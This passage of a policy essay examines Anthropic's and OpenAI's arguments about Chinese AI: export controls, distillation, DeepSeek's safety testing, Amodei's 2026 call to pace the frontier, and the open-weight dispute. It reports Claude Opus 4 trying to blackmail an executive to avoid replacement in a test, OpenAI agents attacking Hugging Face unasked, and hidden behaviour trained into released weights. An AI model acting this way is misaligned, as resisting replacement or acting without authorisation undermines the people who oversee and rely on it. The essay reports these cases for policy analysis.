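Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that China "meaningfully lags only on compute" (computing power). If chips decide the outcome and China's domestic supply is as small as Anthropic believes, Chinese models should be much further behind than they are. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent US chips in foreign data centres and distil US models using thousands of fake accounts. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the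 company said distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap rapidly.

The original essay took no position on distillation. If Anthropic is now right about how important distillation is, chip export controls were never enough to produce the lead Amodei wanted. The controls also had gaps, so we can't tell from the record what well-enforced controls would have done.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

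In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to start using the US lead to improve their models more slowly, so that work on safety could keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since about that summer. The second was that in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

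The first reason reverses part of the 2025 essay, in which Amodei wrote that the US might use AI that builds better AI to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. By 2026, he thought companies should pursue such AI "very carefully, if at all".

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

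The plan keeps Amodei's 2025 reasoning about China. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as writing that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" US companies hold over authoritarian states. To protect that lead, he wanted to keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop unauthorised distillation and improve security at AI companies.

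The US could slow its own AI progress and still widen its lead if export controls slowed China more. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but CAISI estimated the US lead at about eight months. The true lead may be longer, since companies may have stronger models they haven't released. Even so, taking the extra time without losing the lead would probably require either much more effective controls or a Chinese slowdown.

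In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) objected to giving up any of the US lead. Other critics doubted that companies would use the lead to work on safety. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic days before the essay appeared. He wrote in posts quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf argued that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

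In his defence, Amodei argues that slowing down earlier would have achieved little. Researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of capable agents from the weaker models of 2023, whereas he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and had begun working with embedded evaluators.

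That is some evidence of restraint by one company. But the US was ahead throughout the period when, by Amodei's account, development accelerated dangerously. His 2025 argument relied on US law to make companies use a lead well, and in November 2026 he was still proposing such a law, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Ding also doubts the underlying assumption. He cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors to an AI race sometimes reduces the danger. The model concerns the number of teams more than the size of a lead, so it shows only that the link between competition and safety is less simple than Amodei suggests.

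### Whether seeking a lead makes cooperation harder

The third step of Amodei's plan needs China's help, but Ding argues that the tighter chip controls that protect the US lead will undermine cooperation on safety, particularly if the best way to verify an agreement is through the chips themselves. He accepts that the controls might still be worth it, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge this drawback.

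Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but warns that a large US lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt US AI development before the advantage became permanent. This fear is easy to understand, since in his 2025 essay Amodei openly hoped for a "commanding and long-lasting lead".

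Amodei had told Schneider that the US would not use its lead to "crush our adversaries". It would use the lead, which he thought could never exceed two years, to negotiate international rules from a position of strength. It could also sell China access to powerful models for drug development or energy while blocking military uses. His later writing makes that reassurance harder to accept. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that in January 2026 he advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which goes well beyond preventing China from dominating others.

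The Hugging Face attack was the kind of evidence Amodei had said might change minds, though it fell far short of a threat to civilisation. It did not immediately persuade the Chinese or US government. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering" and that President Trump showed no interest. Singer thought China's position might change if its companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

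Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in November and called for more coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The hotline suggests that some cooperation is possible despite the controls, but reporting an accident requires much less of either country than slowing down.

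## How OpenAI and Anthropic took the criticism to the US government

In early 2025, the Trump administration asked for public comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Anthropic replied on 6 March and OpenAI a week later, and both cited R1. Anthropic used it to ask for government testing of powerful models, including American ones. OpenAI used DeepSeek's rise to ask for relief from state AI laws and for limits on Chinese technology.

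### OpenAI's comparison with Huawei

Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's filing. He thought R1 was noteworthy as "a gauge of the state of this competition" with China, since the model's capabilities were at best equal to those of several US models.

He likened DeepSeek to Huawei. He argued that building DeepSeek's models into critical infrastructure carried a significant risk because the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate them. He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and said its users gave up their privacy and security, because Chinese law requires the company to comply with demands for user data.

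In his only sentence about harmful answers, Lehane wrote that DeepSeek's models "more willingly generate how-to's" for crimes such as identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and he blamed this on the Party's attitude to American intellectual property. As evidence, he linked to Cisco's jailbreak test, which did not examine the Party's views and in which OpenAI's own GPT-4o had also done badly.

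The privacy argument rests on a confusion between the downloadable model and DeepSeek's own app. People who use the app send their data to DeepSeek, but they can avoid this by downloading the free weights and running them on their own computers. The US company Perplexity also offered a version of R1 further trained to remove its censorship, as Ding mentions in ChinAI.

The warning about manipulation is harder to dismiss, because a developer could train hidden behaviour into a model before releasing the weights. But Lehane gave no evidence that DeepSeek had done this. The only evidence he gave that the state controlled the company was the state's legal power to make demands of it.

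Lehane wanted the US to sort countries into three tiers for AI exports, and he proposed the ban as one of the security rules that could apply to data centres in the most trusted tier. The rule would ban Chinese equipment "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It is unclear whether he meant all Chinese models or only those that violate privacy. If he meant only those, a data centre could perhaps still run a copy of R1 that sent nothing to China.

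Much of the filing concerned US regulation. OpenAI wanted federal law to override state regulations on "frontier model security", citing California's SB 1047 as an example. That bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. OpenAI also wanted federal testing to be "purely voluntary" and to keep the right to train on copyrighted material, partly because Chinese companies were unlikely to respect copyright. So OpenAI criticised DeepSeek's weak safeguards while asking for protection from state laws that might have made safeguards compulsory for US companies.

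### Anthropic's request for government testing

In a section on testing, Anthropic argued that R1's failure to refuse bioweapons questions showed why the government must be able to quickly assess future models, "foreign or domestic". It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), have NIST develop security tests with the intelligence agencies, and give testers access to classified computing systems.

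This argument works even if R1 was harmless, because its release showed that a company outside US jurisdiction could release a capable model worldwide before any US agency had examined it. The next such model might be dangerous.

Anthropic wrote that developers "like Anthropic" should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks. It said the government first needed the means to gather such evidence, and it did not yet ask for compulsory tests.

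Anthropic made its chip proposals in a separate section that did not mention R1's safety. It wanted export controls on the H20, anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries that hosted more than 50,000 US chips, and more money for enforcement. At the time, buyers in many countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic wanted to lower that threshold.

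The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* points out that neither company discussed how free models might threaten its business of selling access to closed ones. Google's filing did not mention DeepSeek at all.

The heads of the other leading labs had been more complimentary. In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 "an impressive model" and welcomed the competition. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in February that it was probably the best work he had seen from China, though he saw no new scientific advance in it. Criticism of R1's safety came mainly from Anthropic, while OpenAI's objections were mostly about the Chinese state.

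### Clark's testimony to Congress

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark testified to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he argued that the US had to both win the race to build powerful AI and make it safe. He said companies like Anthropic reduced the risk of misuse through testing and controls, while DeepSeek's models had the same risks "without the interventions". The main intervention Anthropic had found in them was training to conform to Party doctrine.

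Clark's example of an accident risk came from Anthropic's own model. In a fictional scenario where a company planned to replace it, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Clark said models from every major lab behaved similarly in tests. He concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". This argument is about who has authority over developers, so it would apply even if DeepSeek's safeguards were excellent.

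Anthropic first published the refusal counts for 24 bioweapons questions in June, in an addendum to the testimony, less than five months after Amodei's podcast remark. Clark repeated them in September. He wrote in the addendum that R1-0528 fell well below an "expected 50% refusal threshold", which one of the two Claude models only just reached. He did not explain why a model should be expected to refuse only half of such questions.

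The addendum also reports results from a set of capability tests on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens. The original R1 scored about 17 out of 100, R1-0528 about 22, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4 over 80. Anthropic had implied such a gap in its March filing but gave no figures.

Clark judged that R1 lagged about six months behind the best US models overall. On the hardest questions in a test about biological weaponisation, however, R1 did better than the newest Claude models, and both companies' models beat human experts. Clark called this an "interesting exception" and gave no scores. The result deserved more explanation, because Amodei had warned about a model that rarely refuses and outperforms experts, although answering hard questions falls far short of helping someone produce a weapon.

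Clark recommended stronger export controls, more money for CAISI's testing and faster government adoption of AI. He also wanted CAISI to keep its tests confidential.

### "Unlike all U.S. frontier AI labs"

Clark also told the committee that, "unlike all U.S. frontier AI Labs", DeepSeek had no published policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous capabilities and add suitable guardrails. In written answers that September, he made the broader claim that DeepSeek had not publicly committed to "the basics of responsible model development and deployment". Elsewhere in those answers, he referred only to "major" US labs and said that "most" US models had guardrails.

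He was right that DeepSeek had no safety framework. His claim about all US labs was weaker, because xAI had only a draft in June and finalised it in August. In his broader claim, he also overlooked the Chinese commitments that DeepSeek had signed in December 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had described as part of a "surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries.

However, there were reasons to doubt DeepSeek's commitment. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek was absent when Chinese companies renewed and slightly expanded their pledges in July 2025. That month CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, tested 15 models, including two of DeepSeek's. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that the institute anonymised most of its results, so the public learned little about any one company.

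US companies did not always publish safety results on time either. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. DeepSeek took about eight months to publish its safety report on R1, which came out a week after Clark submitted his answers.

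Some published US reports also left out important tests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards in place, which makes it hard to tell whether the model refused to answer or lacked the knowledge. The paper also found no safety evaluation in the model card for DeepSeek-V3. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Google DeepMind to publish results for models without guardrails.

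Having a framework does not guarantee openness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on how far their frameworks committed them to sharing test results. Anthropic scored highest at 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%, and the lowest score was 0%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it did not commit to publishing results. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. DeepSeek accepted such terms in 2026 for a single evaluation by Concordia AI, not as a standing commitment.

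Clark's contrast therefore holds for Anthropic and, less strongly, for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not for US companies as a group. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute placed xAI and Meta in the same lower tier as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. In the next edition of its index, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the institute called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one".

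### From DeepSeek to Chinese labs in general

On 14 May 2026, Anthropic extended the criticism to Chinese labs as a group in its paper on two scenarios for 2028. It wrote that "as of last year", only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cited CAISI's jailbreak result for R1-0528 and an outside test in which the model Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused dangerous requests much less often than US models.

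The count of 3 in 13 is difficult to check because Anthropic did not name the 13 labs or the three that had published results, or explain what counted as a result. DeepSeek should be among the three if the count ran to the end of 2025 and included journal supplements. Anthropic gave no equivalent count for US labs. The Decoder repeated the figure without "as of last year" and wrote that only three labs had published evaluations "so far", which made a 2025 count sound current.

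Anthropic also left out work that Clark himself had noticed. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks and an evaluation of Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers, Clark observed that this work had moved closer to US and British evaluations in its subjects and methods. It makes the overall situation look less bleak, but it doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's count, since a research lab testing other developers' models is different from a company reporting on its own.

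In March 2025, Anthropic cited R1's willingness to answer as a reason for the government to test all powerful models. In the 2028 paper, it cited Chinese labs' poor safety record as part of its case for a large US lead. Anthropic argued that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It proposed tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of US AI, none of which would require anyone, Chinese or American, to test a model.

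The paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls.

### The charge of commercial motive

The official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily replied in June with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), calling the paper a lobbying document meant to make Anthropic look superior, weaken its rivals and win it customers abroad. The newspaper noted that Anthropic charged dozens of times more than DeepSeek for the same amount of text. It explicitly set aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals and did not dispute the figures on safety testing.

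The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026) reports that insiders in China's AI industry said Chinese companies were reducing risks in their own way and that people should not judge them "through a Western lens". Cultural context may explain differences over political or social content, but it is a weaker defence for bioweapons, since a pathogen is equally dangerous in China and the US.

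The criticism grew after Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing AI development. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, cited Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who said Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. In the same report, Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who had once worked with Amodei, said companies that portray AI as decisive for national security look like "strategic infrastructure", which raises their value. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said it was contradictory to ask China to cooperate on safety while trying to slow its progress.

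Ding, who is American, also questioned Anthropic's standing to complain about distillation, because the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it pirated half a million books. He thought the 2028 paper had attracted too little criticism, partly because many of the people best qualified to criticise it worked for Anthropic or hoped to.

The angriest response came from Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run efficiently. On 13 September 2026, he published a personal blog post about a future in which a few companies control the best AI. Zhang (2026) translates the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He said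 he had stayed at DeepSeek because it made powerful AI that anyone could use.

Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but reports that Chinese readers overwhelmingly supported the post. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to remove it. Liu did not discuss safety testing. Like Amodei, he fears that the wrong organisation will control the most powerful AI, though they disagree about which organisation that is. Both also see themselves as caught in a race that would continue without them.

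Zhang thinks Amodei sincerely believes that democracies must lead in AI, and that Chinese analysts are wrong to explain him entirely by his company's finances. Conviction and profit are hard to separate, since both would lead Anthropic to support chip controls. Its request for tests of its own models is better evidence of sincerity because the tests would impose costs on Anthropic, but it is not conclusive, since a large company can afford tests that might keep smaller rivals out.

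### Amodei's answer on open-weight models

That suspicion became a public dispute in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia has its own commercial interest in open models, since companies that run them need chips.

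Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the letter, leaving Anthropic the only leading lab to decline. OpenAI's position had changed considerably since 2025, when it proposed banning some Chinese models from data centres.

Amodei answered on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He conceded that banning US businesses from using them would shield Anthropic from competition, but argued that it would do little for security. Such a ban would be unlikely to affect terrorists, he reasoned, because they are unlikely to be running legitimate US businesses, and the Chinese military could use a powerful model whether or not its developer released the weights.

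The 2025 documents support his denial. Anthropic came closest to contradicting it when it asked, in both the March filing and Clark's testimony, for export restrictions on "certain model weights". The US rule then in place controlled the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones, so this request did not necessarily cover open models.

Amodei proposed chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had consistently advocated all three. This is roughly true of testing, but in March 2025 the company made mandatory tests conditional on further evidence, and its 2028 paper did not propose them.

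Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions before release. The testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thought China might agree because AI-enabled bioweapons threatened it too.

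Equal treatment in testing could still affect open-weight models more. Suppose two models have the same dangerous knowledge, and the closed one passes because its filters block harmful requests. If testers assume, as they should, that users will remove the open model's safeguards, the open one fails. Amodei allowed for better ways of protecting open models but did not say what a developer should do if none worked. A mandatory test that could block release would amount to a ban on open weights for a sufficiently dangerous model. DeepSeek accepts a similar principle in its framework of December 2026, though its ethics committee, not a government, would decide.
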